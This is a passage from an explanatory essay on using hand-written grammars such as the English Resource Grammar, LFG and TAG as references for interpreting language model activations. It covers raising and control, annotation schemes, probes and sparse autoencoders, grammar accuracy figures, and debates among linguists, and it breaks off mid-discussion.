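# Hand-Built Grammars as a Reference for Interpreting Language Models

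## What is being compared: written grammars and learned activations

A deep grammar is a hand-written, machine-readable grammar that gives each sentence a full syntactic analysis and, from it, a predicate-argument structure. This structure records which words or phrases fill which roles of each verb, adjective or other predicate. Linguists have spent decades building such grammars, mostly within three theories: Head-driven Phrase Structure Grammar (HPSG), Lexical Functional Grammar (LFG) and Tree-Adjoining Grammar (TAG). Engineers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict words in enormous amounts of text, without giving them a grammar. A trained model computes long lists of numbers for every word it processes, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent.

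If a model has learned from text alone who did what to whom in a sentence, a grammar that holds this information for the same sentence might serve as a reference for checking what researchers think they have found in the model. Few researchers have tried this with the output of a deep grammar. Most relevant studies use simpler annotation, and the difference matters more than it might seem.

The written grammars are the older of the two. Aravind Joshi and colleagues introduced TAG in 1975; LFG followed in the late 1970s and HPSG in the mid-1980s, by the dates in Przepiórkowski's *LFG and HPSG*. The largest implemented HPSG grammar of English is the English Resource Grammar (ERG), which its developers have extended by hand since the early 1990s. Ivanova, Oepen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Who Did What to Whom?* that they did so independently of the Penn Treebank, a collection of news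 sentences stored with their grammatical analyses, from which most English parsers of the period learned. On the statistical side, Wu, Peng and Smith (2020), in *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies*, describe an earlier practice in which engineers trained separate linguistic modules, such as parsers, on data that experts had annotated, and ran them as a first step in larger systems. Pretraining on raw text then replaced the modules. Someone wrote each rule in the ERG, usually for a reason, whereas nobody designed the regularities that RoBERTa-base, one of the models Wu and colleagues studied, learned and stores somewhere in its 125 million parameters.

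### How the three frameworks get from words to roles

HPSG describes words and phrases as bundles of typed features. An object's type determines which features it has, and two descriptions can merge only if their values are compatible. Müller (2013), in *HPSG*, illustrates this with the German phrase *die Frau*, "the woman". The noun is singular and fits any of the four German cases, while the article, when singular, fits only nominative and accusative, so the merged description is singular and either nominative or accusative. The same device, structure sharing, links arguments to roles. In Przepiórkowski's worked example, "She loves you", the entry for "loves" lists the subject and complement that the verb still needs, and also contains a relation with an actor slot and an undergoer slot. Combining the verb with "you" removes the complement from the list and puts the index of "you", a label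 for whoever the word refers to, in the undergoer slot. Adding "she" does the same for the subject and the actor slot. The verb and every phrase built on it share one semantic value, so the complete sentence has the relation with both slots filled. Flickinger (2023), the ERG's author, puts most of the constraints in the lexicon and uses only a small number of phrase structure rules.

The ERG represents the resulting meaning in Minimal Recursion Semantics (MRS). Its basic unit is the elementary predication, a single relation with its arguments, which usually corresponds to one word. In *Minimal Recursion Semantics*, Copestake, Flickinger and colleagues (2005) keep these units in a flat, unordered list. Ordinary logic nests them, which adds bracketing unrelated to meaning, so "fierce black cat" and a translation of its Spanish counterpart can come out as different formulas. Some nesting does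 affect meaning, though, because a totally flat list would give "every white horse is old" and "every old horse is white" the same representation. MRS therefore gives each predication a label called a handle. When one predication takes another as an argument, the argument slot contains the other's handle. Argument roles come from a small fixed set. The ERG developers' documentation page *ErgSemantics_Basics* numbers the ordinary ones from ARG0 upwards, where ARG0 stands for the event or thing itself and ARG1, ARG2 and so on stand for its participants.

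LFG pairs a phrase tree, the c-structure, with an f-structure, a table of grammatical functions such as subject and object, and maps nodes of the tree to parts of the table. Word order and phrase structure vary a great deal between languages, but LFG keeps most of that variation in the tree, so f-structures are more alike across languages. An attribute called PRED holds the predicate-argument information. For "She loves you" its value is 'love⟨SUBJ, OBJ⟩', which means that the verb has two semantic arguments, supplied by the subject and object. PRED remains the most compact place to look when comparing constructions, although Przepiórkowski considers it largely redundant because current LFG adds a semantic structure in which love is a relation with two numbered arguments.

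Tree-adjoining grammar (TAG) builds sentences by combining small trees, called elementary trees. Each one contains a word, its anchor, and slots for that word's arguments. The tree for "loves" is a whole clause with an empty noun-phrase slot before the verb and another after it. Substitution puts a tree into an empty slot, while adjunction splits a tree at an inner node and inserts another tree there. The derivation tree records which tree went into which, and for a simple clause it gives the predicate-argument structure almost directly. For example, if "she" went into the first slot of "loves", she is the one who loves.

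### Kim seemed to leave, Kim tried to leave

These two sentences differ only in one verb. Linguists call the construction with "seemed" raising and the one with "tried" control. In both, Kim is the understood subject of "leave". "Tried" also gives Kim the role of the one trying, whereas "seemed" describes the situation of Kim's leaving and gives Kim no additional role.

Linguists have several tests for this contrast, so it doesn't rest only on intuitions about meaning. One uses the "it" in weather sentences, which refers to nothing and so cannot fill a role. Abeillé (2024), in *Control and raising*, notes that "It seems to rain this morning" is fine, while "It wants to rain tomorrow" is odd because "want", a control verb like "try", needs someone to do the wanting. Another test uses idioms. "The cat seems to be out of the bag" can still mean that a secret has got out, but "The cat wants to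 be out of the bag" requires an actual cat. Bender (2017), in *Raising & Control Safari*, includes a test that uses the passive. "Skeptics continue to question your hypothesis" means much the same as "Your hypothesis continues to be questioned by skeptics", which makes "continue" a raising verb. "Reporters tried to interview the candidate" and "The candidate tried to be interviewed by reporters" describe different people's efforts. The pair of sentences about Kim is only the simplest case. Through their work on the ERG, its developers listed what Bender gives, in quotation marks, as "42" variants of raising and control, some of them with adjectives or with adverbs such as "too".

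HPSG assigns the two sentences the same tree. In Abeillé's account, both verbs take a subject and an infinitive phrase that still lacks its own subject, but their lexical entries differ. The entry for "seem" contains a relation with one slot, for the situation that the infinitive describes. The entry for "want", a control verb like "try", has a second slot for the person who wants. With a raising verb like "seem", the subject of the main verb and the missing subject of the infinitive are the same object, including its grammatical features, while with control verbs they share only an index. In Icelandic, for example, the verb for "lack" takes an accusative subject, which stays accusative under "seem" but becomes nominative under the control verb "hope", as the main verb requires.

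The documentation page *ErgSemantics_ControlRelations* gives the ERG's pattern for "Kim tried to leave". With the predicate names filled in, and with x2 standing for Kim, it looks like this:

```
h0: try(ARG0 e1, ARG1 x2, ARG2 h3)
h4: leave(ARG0 e5, ARG1 x2)
h3 =q h4
```

The variable x2 occurs twice, as ARG1 of trying and as ARG1 of leaving. The last line connects the handle in the second slot of "try" to the predication for "leave" (the q allows a quantifier to come between them). Abeillé's entry for "seem", put into the same notation, yields:

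```
h0: seem(ARG0 e1, ARG1 h3)
h4: leave(ARG0 e5, ARG1 x2)
h3 =q h4
```

Here Kim appears once, as the one who leaves.

LFG represents the contrast between "try" and "seem" by placing SUBJ inside or outside the angle brackets in the verb's PRED value. Functions inside the brackets are semantic arguments. The standard value for "try" is 'try⟨SUBJ, XCOMP⟩', where XCOMP is the function of an infinitive phrase whose subject comes from outside the phrase. The value for "seem" is 'seem⟨XCOMP⟩SUBJ', so the syntax requires a subject, but "seem" gives it no semantic role. Both entries include the equation (↑ SUBJ) = (↑ XCOMP SUBJ), which makes the subject of the main verb the subject of "leave" as well.

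TAG distinguishes "seemed" from "tried" by the shapes of their trees. The elementary tree for "seemed" is a piece of verb phrase with no subject slot. Kim goes into the subject slot of the tree for "to leave", and "seemed" adjoins in the middle of that tree, separating Kim from the infinitive. The tree for "tried" is a clause with its own subject slot, and Kim goes there. In the standard treatment, "to leave" has a silent subject called PRO, and a feature on "tried" links PRO to Kim. The derivation therefore connects Kim directly to "tried" but to "leave" only through that extra link, so someone who read roles from the derivation tree alone would miss that Kim is the one who leaves.

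### What simpler annotation keeps

Interpretability researchers rarely work with full MRS. One reduced form they use is DM (DELPH-IN MRS-derived dependencies), which consists of labelled arcs directly between words. DELPH-IN is the consortium that maintains the ERG and related grammars. In the conversion that Ivanova and colleagues describe, the software first drops the variables and the information about scope, which leaves a graph of predications joined by their role labels. It then removes or merges the nodes that match no word in the sentence, such as the silent quantifier on a bare plural. Words without meaning of their own, including the "to" of an infinitive, get no arcs. The original formula can't be recovered from DM, which keeps only the information about roles. The version that Wu and colleagues used has 59 role labels, and a word may be the argument of several others.

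Universal Dependencies (UD) is a more widely used and shallower scheme, with guidelines for dozens of languages. In its basic form every word attaches to exactly one head word, so the result is always a tree. The guidelines page for Universal Dependencies' *xcomp*, a relation whose name comes from LFG, defines it as a clause that is a core argument, has no subject of its own, and necessarily takes its understood subject from an argument outside. Raising and control both meet that definition. Among the examples are "I started to work there yesterday", with a verb that Abeillé counts as raising, and "Sue asked George to respond to her offer", which is control. Applied to the sentences about Kim, the two schemes give these arcs, each with its head first:

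| | Kim seemed to leave | Kim tried to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Basic UD | nsubj(seemed, Kim); xcomp(seemed, leave); mark(leave, to) | nsubj(tried, Kim); xcomp(tried, leave); mark(leave, to) |
| DM | ARG1(seemed, leave); ARG1(leave, Kim) | ARG1(tried, Kim); ARG2(tried, leave); ARG1(leave, Kim) |

The UD trees for the "seemed" and "tried" sentences are identical apart from the verbs. UD also has an enhanced version, which permits extra arcs and would add one marking Kim as the subject of "leave". But it would add that arc in both sentences and keep the subject arc between Kim and the main verb in both, so it doesn't distinguish "seemed" from "tried" either. Finding UD structure in a model therefore cannot show that the model distinguishes raising from control.

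### Activations and the methods for interpreting them

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector, called an activation, for each token. In RoBERTa-base, each of the twelve layers produces a vector of 768 unlabeled numbers per token. Grammars describe words, so comparing them with activations requires a way to match tokens to words. When Wu and colleagues fed DM graphs into RoBERTa, they averaged the vectors of all the pieces of each word.

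RoBERTa uses the words on both sides of a token, but most chatbots run on models that use only what comes before it. In such a model, the activations at "Kim" are identical in both sentences because the text up to that point is the same. If the model represents Kim as having a role in trying and none in seeming, it can do so only from the main verb onwards.

A probe is a small classifier or linear map that researchers train to recover a chosen property from activations. Wu and colleagues start with a pretrained model and a dataset annotated with the property, such as a corpus with DM graphs. They freeze the model so that its activations cannot adapt to the task, then train a simple linear parser to predict each graph's arcs and labels from the activations alone. The parser has to be simple because a powerful one could learn the grammar on its own, and its success would then reveal little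 about the model. For comparison, they train a second, "ceiling" parser with extra layers and let the model's weights change. The gap between the two parsers' performance on held-out sentences estimates how much of the structure was already easy to extract.

Structural probes, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, look for the geometry of a whole tree. The distance between two words in a syntax tree is the number of arcs on the path between them. The probe is a matrix $B$ that maps activations into a new space, where the squared distance between the words $i$ and $j$, with activations $h_i$ and $h_j$, is

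$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = (B(h_i - h_j))^{\top}(B(h_i - h_j)).$$

Training adjusts $B$ to minimize the average difference between these squared distances and the distances in the tree, over all pairs of words in many sentences. If the same matrix works for sentences outside the training set, the tree is in some sense present in the activations. The method ignores the labels and direction of the arcs, so it cannot distinguish a subject from an object at the same distance from their verb.

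UD gives the probe the same target distances for both sentences about Kim: one step from Kim to the main verb, one from the main verb to "leave", and two from Kim to "leave". DM gives different distances for the two sentences. With "tried", Kim and the two verbs are all one step apart, forming a triangle, which no tree can contain. With "seemed", Kim is one step from "leave" and two from the main verb. A distance probe with DM as its target could therefore be tested on whether it distinguishes the two sentences.

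Both kinds of probe require the researcher to choose a property in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the basic version, an activation $x$ becomes a list of feature strengths $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the network rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. Researchers then collect the passages where a feature is strongest, find what they have in common, often using another language model, and label the feature accordingly.

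None of these methods shows that the model uses what they find. To test this, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change an activation and observe what changes downstream. For example, they might erase one direction from the vector at "tried", or replace that vector with the one from "seemed", and then measure whether the model becomes less likely to answer yes when asked if Kim made an attempt.

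### Why interpretability needs something to check against

Each of these methods returns an answer that usually sounds reasonable. Suppose an SAE feature in a model like RoBERTa, which uses the words on both sides, is active on "Kim" in "Kim slept", on "the committee" in "The committee voted" and on a few hundred similar phrases. Someone labels it "the one who performs the action of the main verb". The label fits every passage they looked at, but "grammatical subject of the main verb" would also fit them all, and "first noun phrase in the sentence" would fit nearly all of them. Nothing inside the model is labelled with the right description, and the three descriptions agree so often in ordinary text that collecting more passages like these will not show which one is right.

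A deep grammar can help because its analyses distinguish being a verb's subject from performing its action. In "Kim seemed to leave", Kim is the subject of "seemed" but has no semantic role in it. If the feature is just as strong on "Kim" there as in "Kim tried to leave", the label about performing the action looks wrong, and the one about subjects looks better. A researcher could have found this problem with the ERG but not with UD. The ERG's developers also wrote it without reference to any neural network, so it is unlikely to share any mistake the researcher made about this one.

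A grammar might be used to confirm a reading of a model or to expose a false one, and these uses need different evidence. Agreement on a thousand sentences like "Kim slept" confirms hardly anything, because every rival description predicts it too. Agreement supports a reading only on sentences where simpler descriptions give a different answer. A single clear disagreement can count more heavily against a reading, but only if the grammar analyses that sentence correctly and the reading was a claim about roles in the first place. A model might also classify "seem" and "try" in a way no linguist has described, in which case the mismatch would reflect how the model works rather than an error in the reading.

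## How far the grammars can be trusted as a reference

How often are a deep grammar's analyses right? The developers have measured parts of the answer, mostly for the ERG.

It is easy to check where an arc in an ERG analysis came from, because every arc comes from a particular lexical entry or rule. *Layers of Interpretation* (Bender, Flickinger and colleagues, 2015) gives the full ERG analysis of "Every person failed to eat". The relation for "fail" has one slot, which holds the eating, and the person appears only as the one who eats. This pattern, which "seem" shares, comes from the lexical entry for "fail".

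Tracing the arc doesn't settle whether that entry is true of English. The weather test supports it, since "It failed to rain" is fine. But "Kim failed to open the jar" suggests rather strongly that Kim made an attempt, and a linguist could argue for a second "fail" with a slot for the person attempting. If a probe gave Kim a role in the failing, that would count as a mistake against a reference with only the raising entry, even though the probe might be right. Bender and colleagues mention another disputed link, between a participle and the subject of the clause it modifies. In "Walking home, Kim saw a fox", the grammar of English may require that Kim is the walker, or readers may work it out, as they work out who a pronoun refers to.

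The developers know that some rules are too permissive. *Measuring Implemented Grammar Evolution* (Flickinger 2018) compares two versions of the ERG four years apart. The older version had no general rule for compounds whose first noun is plural, such as "weapons production", and relied on a list of common cases. The newer version has the rule, and 1,055 sentences in its treebank use it. The newer version also accepts "flowers garden", which the older one rejected. This does little harm to a study of roles, but a researcher who used the ERG to decide which strings are grammatical would wrongly count "flowers garden" as one of them.

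### What 94% coverage means

The ERG's 2025 release contains 298 syntactic types, 1,398 lexical types (classes of words that behave alike in syntax) and 44,366 lexical entries. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) reports these counts and uses the grammar to analyze news prose written by people and by models. It also quotes the release documentation's figure of 94% coverage for reasonably well-edited English text.

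A sentence counts as covered here if the parser returns at least one complete analysis, though the parser may return several thousand that are all wrong. For the older version, Flickinger reports both how many sentences got any analysis and how many got one that a human annotator accepted.

| Text | Any analysis, older version | Accepted analysis, older version | Accepted analysis, 2018 version |
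|---|---|---|---|
| Essay on open-source software | 92% | 79% | 93% |
| Wikipedia articles | 92% | 80% | 89% |
| Brown corpus (mixed genres) | 94% | 83% | 91% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 96% | 88% | 93% |
| Customer emails | 97% | 95% | 98% |

About 13% of the Wikipedia sentences that the older version could parse had no acceptable analysis among those the annotator saw. The 94% for the 2025 release counts sentences with any analysis, correct or not, so the share with a correct one is presumably lower. A researcher who keeps only the sentences with an accepted analysis will tend to lose the long and unusual ones. Sentences average nine tokens in the emails and 22 in the essay.

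The table also shows why a study has to name the version it used. Between the two versions, the ERG gained about 40 syntactic rules, including rules for a parenthetical adjective ("the parent (subsuming) class") and for a measure phrase after a noun ("Summit hike, 20 km"). Flickinger points out that part of the improvement comes from better annotation software. He suggests measuring how many recorded analyses changed between versions, but he doesn't give that number, which would be the most useful one for anyone using the grammar as a reference.

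### How one analysis is chosen among many

"Kim tried to leave on Monday" has at least two analyses. Either Kim made the attempt on Monday, or Monday was the day Kim meant to leave. In DM, the first argument of "on" is "tried" in the first analysis and "leave" in the second. Both readings are good English, so the grammar has to allow both, and the choice between them has to come from outside the grammar. In longer sentences, such choices multiply into hundreds or thousands of analyses.

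Oepen and Flickinger (2019), in *The ERG at MRP 2019*, describe the automatic method. The parser builds every analysis that the grammar allows, storing shared parts only once. A statistical model then ranks the complete derivations. For a sentence $s$ with the set of derivations $D(s)$, it gives the derivation $d$ the probability

$$p(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(d))}{\sum_{d' \in D(s)} \exp(w \cdot f(d'))},$$

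where $f(d)$ lists features of the derivation, such as which rules occur inside which others, and $w$ holds a weight for each feature. Training adjusts the weights so that the analyses people chose score above the ones they rejected. A user who takes the top-ranked analysis is therefore relying on a hand-written grammar plus a learned component.

The human choices come from the Redwoods treebank, which the developers started around 2001 and which held about 85,000 utterances by the end of 2014. Comparing thousands of trees by hand is impractical, so the software extracts discriminants, the individual points on which the analyses differ, such as whether "crop" is a noun or a verb, or whether "on Monday" modifies "tried". The annotator accepts or rejects discriminants one at a time, and the software discards every analysis that conflicts with each decision, until one analysis remains or the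 annotator concludes that none is right. An expert using this method worked through 2,400 sentences of the Brown corpus in 1,400 minutes, according to Bender and colleagues. The software also stores the annotator's decisions. When the grammar changes, it reapplies them to the new analyses, so the annotator only has to make the decisions that remain.

The older annotation tool showed annotators only the 500 analyses that the statistical model ranked highest, so they never saw the best one if it ranked lower. The newer tool keeps all the analyses. But with either tool, annotators choose only among the ERG's own analyses, so Redwoods contains no others.

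### How well annotators agree

Bender and colleagues measured how consistently people make these choices. Three annotators, all co-authors of the paper, practised on 50 sentences from *The Little Prince*, settled their guidelines, and then worked separately on 150 more. On average, two annotators chose exactly the same full analysis for 70% of these sentences. Agreement on individual argument arcs averaged 0.93 F1, so roughly seven arcs in a hundred had no counterpart in the other person's analysis. The paper cites 0.71 for Abstract Meaning Representation, a scheme in which annotators write the graph freely, although the texts and tasks differed.

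The 0.93 figure measures agreement between annotators, not the accuracy of the reference. If each sentence has one right analysis, at least one of two annotators is wrong wherever they differ, so 7% disagreement implies an average error rate of at least about 3.5% each. Agreement sets no upper limit on the error rate, because the annotators chose from the same list of analyses. If the grammar's entry for "fail" is wrong, every analysis on the list contains that mistake, and the annotators will agree on it.

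The conditions were also favourable, since the annotators were experts who had developed the grammar and the literary sentences were fairly short. Before they turned on extra rules that join fragments of an analysis and leave the connection between them vague, they found an acceptable analysis for 79% to 88% of the sentences, depending on the annotator. Even the grammar's own developers therefore differed by up to nine points on how often it succeeded.

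### What gets lost between MRS and DM

All of these figures concern the ERG's own analyses or a close reduction of them, while an interpretability study is more likely to use DM. The conversion to DM that Ivanova and colleagues describe has already lost scope by its halfway stage, a graph known as Elementary Dependency Structures (EDS). *Robust Incremental Neural Semantic Graph Parsing* (Buys and Blunsom, 2017) describes an alternative graph, Dependency MRS, which avoids this loss because its richer arc labels allow software to convert it back into the original formula.

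MRS uses nesting to separate "every white horse is old" from "every old horse is white", but DM gives both sentences the same three arcs. "Every" binds "horse", and "white" and "old" each have "horse" as their first argument. The two graphs differ only in which adjective is marked as the top. A probe scored only on arcs could get a perfect score on both sentences without distinguishing them.

DM also has at most one node per word. *MRP 2019* (Oepen, Abend and colleagues, 2019) uses an example that begins "A similar technique is almost impossible to apply to other crops". In EDS, "similar" has two nodes, one of them for a comparison, though the sentence doesn't say what the technique is similar to. DM merges the two nodes and has none for "is" or for either "to".

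The words missing from DM are a problem for probing. In a model that processes text from left to right, information about Kim and the trying could plausibly collect at the "to" in "Kim tried to leave", before the next verb arrives. DM omits "to", so it provides nothing to compare with the activation there. That omission is a decision about semantic notation and doesn't imply that the activation is empty.

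### The 2019 shared task

The best-known test of the ERG against learned parsers took place at a 2019 competition, which Oepen and colleagues organised. Eighteen teams built parsers for five kinds of meaning graph, and two of the five, DM and EDS, came from the ERG. For those two, the teams trained on 35,656 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on 3,359 others, more than half of them from the Brown corpus. Oepen and Flickinger ran the ERG with automatic ranking on the same test sentences, outside the official contest. These are the F1 scores on DM, next to two of the strongest data-driven systems:

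| | ERG parser | SJTU–NICT | HIT-SCIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node labels (mostly dictionary forms of words) | 0.987 | 0.949 | 0.930 |
| Labelled arcs | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| All components together | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.951 |

The ERG parser scored highest overall and on EDS (0.952, against 0.945 for the next best). But its lead on DM came largely from the labels. Both learned parsers scored slightly higher than it did on the arcs, which record who did what to whom.

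The comparison also favours the grammar. Oepen and Flickinger concede that the ERG embodies the exact principles that produced the annotators' labels and similar values. A larger advantage is that the correct answers came from analyses the ERG had generated, so its parser only had to pick the right one, while the other systems had to construct the graph. If the ERG is wrong about "fail", the answer key contains the same error, and the ERG's score doesn't drop. A high score is therefore evidence that the parser chooses well among the ERG's analyses, but not that those analyses describe English correctly.

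The useful figure for planning a probing study is 0.912, which estimates how closely an automatically selected analysis matches the one a person would have picked. It suggests that about 9% of the arcs will differ. A researcher who runs the ERG on new text without having a person select the analyses takes on that discrepancy in addition to any errors in the grammar itself. Learned parsers don't avoid the problem, because they are trained to reproduce the same treebank, though they have practical advantages. The neural parser that Buys and Blunsom trained on ERG-derived graphs was less accurate than the grammar's own parser on sentences the grammar could handle, but it processed 529 tokens per second against 7 and could also parse sentences outside the grammar's coverage.

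### ParGram and XTAG

The LFG counterpart is ParGram, a project in which linguists write grammars for many languages with the same software and a shared inventory of grammatical features. Lam and Uí Dhonnchadha (2026), in *Grammar Engineering Meets LLMs*, report that ParGram's members have met monthly since 2023 to compare f-structures. The project's shared treebank, ParGramBank, originally covered twelve languages from six families, with the same 101 sentences in each. Many of the sentences are about tractors because the collection began as a tractor manual. The English, German and Polish grammars cover far more than these sentences, though the treebank is much smaller than Redwoods. Researchers can use it to check whether an interpretation of a model holds across languages, but it is far too small to train a probe on.

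ParGram is stricter than most treebank projects about traceability. Nobody may correct an analysis by hand. If an f-structure is wrong, someone has to fix the grammar and parse the sentence again. The treebank therefore always matches the grammar, but a known error can stay in it until someone has time to fix the grammar.

TAG is in a weaker position. Its developers at the University of Pennsylvania published their last full report on XTAG, its large hand-written grammar of English, in 2001. Later TAG work on English has mostly used grammars extracted automatically from the Penn Treebank. Those grammars inherit the treebank's annotation decisions, so they lack much of the independence that makes a hand-written grammar attractive as a reference.

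### If a model helps to write the reference

That independence is now in question for new grammars as well. In two 2026 studies, linguists tried out language models on ParGram work in Cantonese and Irish. The Cantonese grammar is handcrafted and includes nothing from the models' attempts, which the linguists graded against the handmade analyses.

Lam and Uí Dhonnchadha asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, for the f-structures of 50 sentences in each language. They rated 22% of the Cantonese f-structures, 2% of the Irish and 20% of the English as fully correct. The model got at least some of the predicate-argument relations right in around 70% of cases. Writing the grammar itself proved harder. In *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering?*, Lam (2026) had GPT-5.4 write a small grammar for each Cantonese sentence and judged the f-structure that the grammar would yield. The result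 was fully correct 20% of the time when the model was given only the sentence, and 30% when it was also given the target f-structure. When one grammar had to handle three sentences, none of the results was fully correct, although 86 to 88% of the individual rules were well formed. With the weaker gpt-oss-120b, the most common fault was a missing or wrong list of the arguments a word takes, which a role probe would need from the reference.

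Newer models will do better, so Lam's proposed division of labour matters more than the scores. A model would draft f-structures, linguists would correct them, the model would write grammar rules from the corrected versions, and linguists would refine the rules.

A grammar drafted with a model's help can arguably still serve as an independent check on models, because the source of a hypothesis doesn't affect its truth. If a linguist tests the proposed entry for "fail" with weather sentences and idioms, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model proposed it. This argument works for contrasts with clear tests, but it is weaker where the evidence is thin and a plausible draft is easy to accept without enough checking. In an experiment by Lam and Uí Dhonnchadha, gpt-oss-120b marked the Cantonese words for "farmer" and "driver" as masculine, though Cantonese has no grammatical gender. (They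 allow that the model may have been following some other convention for features.) Suppose an engineer had accepted these entries, and a researcher later found a "masculine" feature active on "farmer" inside a similar model. The grammar would appear to confirm the finding, but the same bias would have produced both the feature and the entry.

Testing a model from another company would help only a little, since companies train on much the same text. A better precaution is to record which entries a model drafted, or to use a version of the grammar from before models drafted any. The latter is easy for the ERG, because its 2014 and 2018 versions are older than any model that could draft entries. Information about a grammar can also reach a model through its training text. Gpt-oss-120b produced recognisable LFG structures without an example in the prompt, so its training text must have included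 some LFG. Agreement between such a model and an LFG grammar may therefore partly reflect what linguists wrote about the grammar.

### How much disagreement would mean nothing

Suppose, as a pure hypothetical, that 7% of the arcs in a reference are wrong. (The figure echoes the disagreement among the ERG's annotators, which is not an error rate.) A probe then names the filler of each role, and a researcher counts how often it differs from the reference. Let $e$ be the share of reference arcs that are wrong and $q$ the share of the probe's answers that are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent and never coincide in the same wrong answer, the expected disagreement is

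$$d = 1 - (1-e)(1-q) = e + q - eq.$$

With $e = 0.07$, this gives:

| Probe's true error | Disagreement with the reference | Share of disagreements in which the probe is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0% | 100% |
| 5% | 11.7% | 57% |
| 10% | 16.3% | 39% |
| 20% | 25.6% | 22% |

A perfect probe would still disagree with the reference on 7% of arcs, and could easily disagree on more in a small test set. In a set of 200 arcs, we expect the reference to have 14 wrong, but anything from about 7 to 21 would be normal. Up to about 21 disagreements are therefore no evidence against the probe. Even if the probe's true error rate is 5%, most of its apparent mistakes are still errors in the reference.

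However, the independence assumption is optimistic. Without it, a measured disagreement of 10% is compatible with a true error anywhere from 3% to 17%. The error is at the high end when the probe repeats the reference's mistakes, which is likely if it learned from the reference. If the ERG's entry for "fail" is wrong, the same error appears in every training sentence containing the word, and the probe can learn it as easily as anything else. A score above 93% would then show only that the probe had learned the grammar's conventions.

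Errors also cluster. Suppose 70 of 1,000 arcs are wrong, and a study concerns the contrast between raising and control, which involves only 50 of the 1,000. If 20 of the wrong arcs are among those 50, the reference is wrong on 40% of the arcs that matter and about 5% of the rest, so the overall error rate of 7% describes neither group. The error rate on those 50 could just as well be lower than average, since "seem" and "try" are among the best-tested verbs in the grammar. The remedy is to check the arcs that matter by hand, including the lexical entries behind them. Choosing the intended analysis takes little time, since the expert who annotated the Brown corpus did about a hundred sentences an hour.

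## Arguments about whether a match should be expected

Even a grammar without errors would be a poor reference for a language model that worked entirely differently. Linguists disagree about how much grammars and models should have in common, but they have mostly argued about what models can teach us about human language. Using a grammar as a reference means using linguistics to interpret the model, so some positions that seem to rule this out are compatible with it.

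Much of the recent debate concerns *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025). The article rejects both the view that models are irrelevant to linguistics because they are so unlike brains and the view that linguistic theory is obsolete because engineers built machines that use language without it.

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, defend the first dismissal. They call language models useless for linguistics because the models are probabilistic, need vast amounts of data and analyse strings of words, while human language depends on a mental system that generates hierarchical structures. Even if all of this were true, a grammar could still help to describe the models, unless a network trained on strings could represent only strings. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't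 Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that people learn language from sound without being limited to representing sounds, and that some probabilistic grammars are also hierarchical.

That reply shows only that a model could have structure. As evidence that models do, Futrell and Mahowald cite an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models on English-like text in which every subject stood next to its verb. The text fitted the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun equally well. On sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the models made the verb agree with the subject. This is good evidence against the claim about strings, although agreement is much simpler than roles.

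### Müller: a model is not a theory

Stefan Müller, whose account of HPSG supplied the example of *die Frau*, argues more narrowly in *Large Language Models* (2025) that a language model is not a theory of language, not even a wrong one. A theory contains general statements that can turn out to be false. A trained network may respect grammatical rules, but it contains no statement of why they hold. He compares training to letting water run over soil in a laboratory until it carves valleys, which produces one example of how a river might run but not a theory of rivers. He thinks a perfect copy of a human brain would not be a theory either.

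Müller's distinction suits the use of grammars as a reference for interpretability, though he doesn't discuss that use. If a model is something to be explained, a grammar doesn't compete with it, and a linguist can use the grammar to describe the model much as she would use it to describe a speaker. In a footnote, he points out that researchers found grammatical dependencies in neural networks because they already had the concept, which Tesnière developed between 1924 and 1954. But a researcher who searches a model for the ERG's categories is unlikely to notice a category that the ERG lacks.

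Müller also gives a reason to expect some agreement, though he doesn't use it that way. He describes parts of speech and features such as case and number as basically the result of distributional analysis, in which linguists spent centuries working out by hand which words occur where. The weather test for raising also depends on which words occur together, and a model trained to predict words has access to the same kind of evidence. Müller expects automatic analysis to miss rare phenomena, such as German sentences that appear to have several phrases before the verb. If he is right, mismatches between models and grammars should be most common in rare constructions, which a researcher could check.

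His main objection to the models is that what they learn about meaning has no connection to the world. A person infers from "He hammered the nail into the wall" that the nail is horizontal, and from the same sentence with "floor" that it is vertical. A model trained only on text can learn this only if the text states it. But the ERG's analysis doesn't record which way the nail points either. In both sentences, someone hammers a nail into something, and a model could represent those roles without any information about nails.

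### Butt: rules with probabilities on top

Butt (2024), in *LLMs and syntactic theory*, works in LFG and wants to combine rules and symbols with gradient information. She argues that people clearly use symbols but are also very good at prediction and track how often words occur together. LFG already allows for this by adding preferences and probabilities to a core of rules. She describes a system in which Kalouli combined symbolic parsers with a neural network to decide whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, then a leading language model, was poor at the logic but good at world knowledge, such as relating "A girl is purchasing a pet" to "A child is buying a dog". The combined system beat the best systems of its time, but this result is from 2020 and is weak evidence about what current models lack.

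Butt doesn't apply her view to activations, but if she is right, the rules are only part of a fair reference. With "Kim tried to leave on Monday", a reader may prefer one of the two readings without ruling out the other. A probe whose output reflected the same preference would lose points if it were scored against a single correct graph. A researcher could instead compare the probe's output with the probabilities from the ERG's ranking model. These are an unreliable substitute for human preferences, because the ranking model learns from annotators' final choices and not from how strongly they preferred them.

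### Futrell and Mahowald: a match, but a messy one

Futrell and Mahowald come closest to predicting a match. They write that if formal semantic structure is at the core of linguistic competence, "it should be ..." They base this partly on an argument from vision research that Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle. There are many ways to sort a list of numbers, but a hard problem with many competing constraints probably has few solutions, so different systems that solve it should end up alike. Networks trained to recognise objects did develop edge detectors resembling those in the visual cortex.

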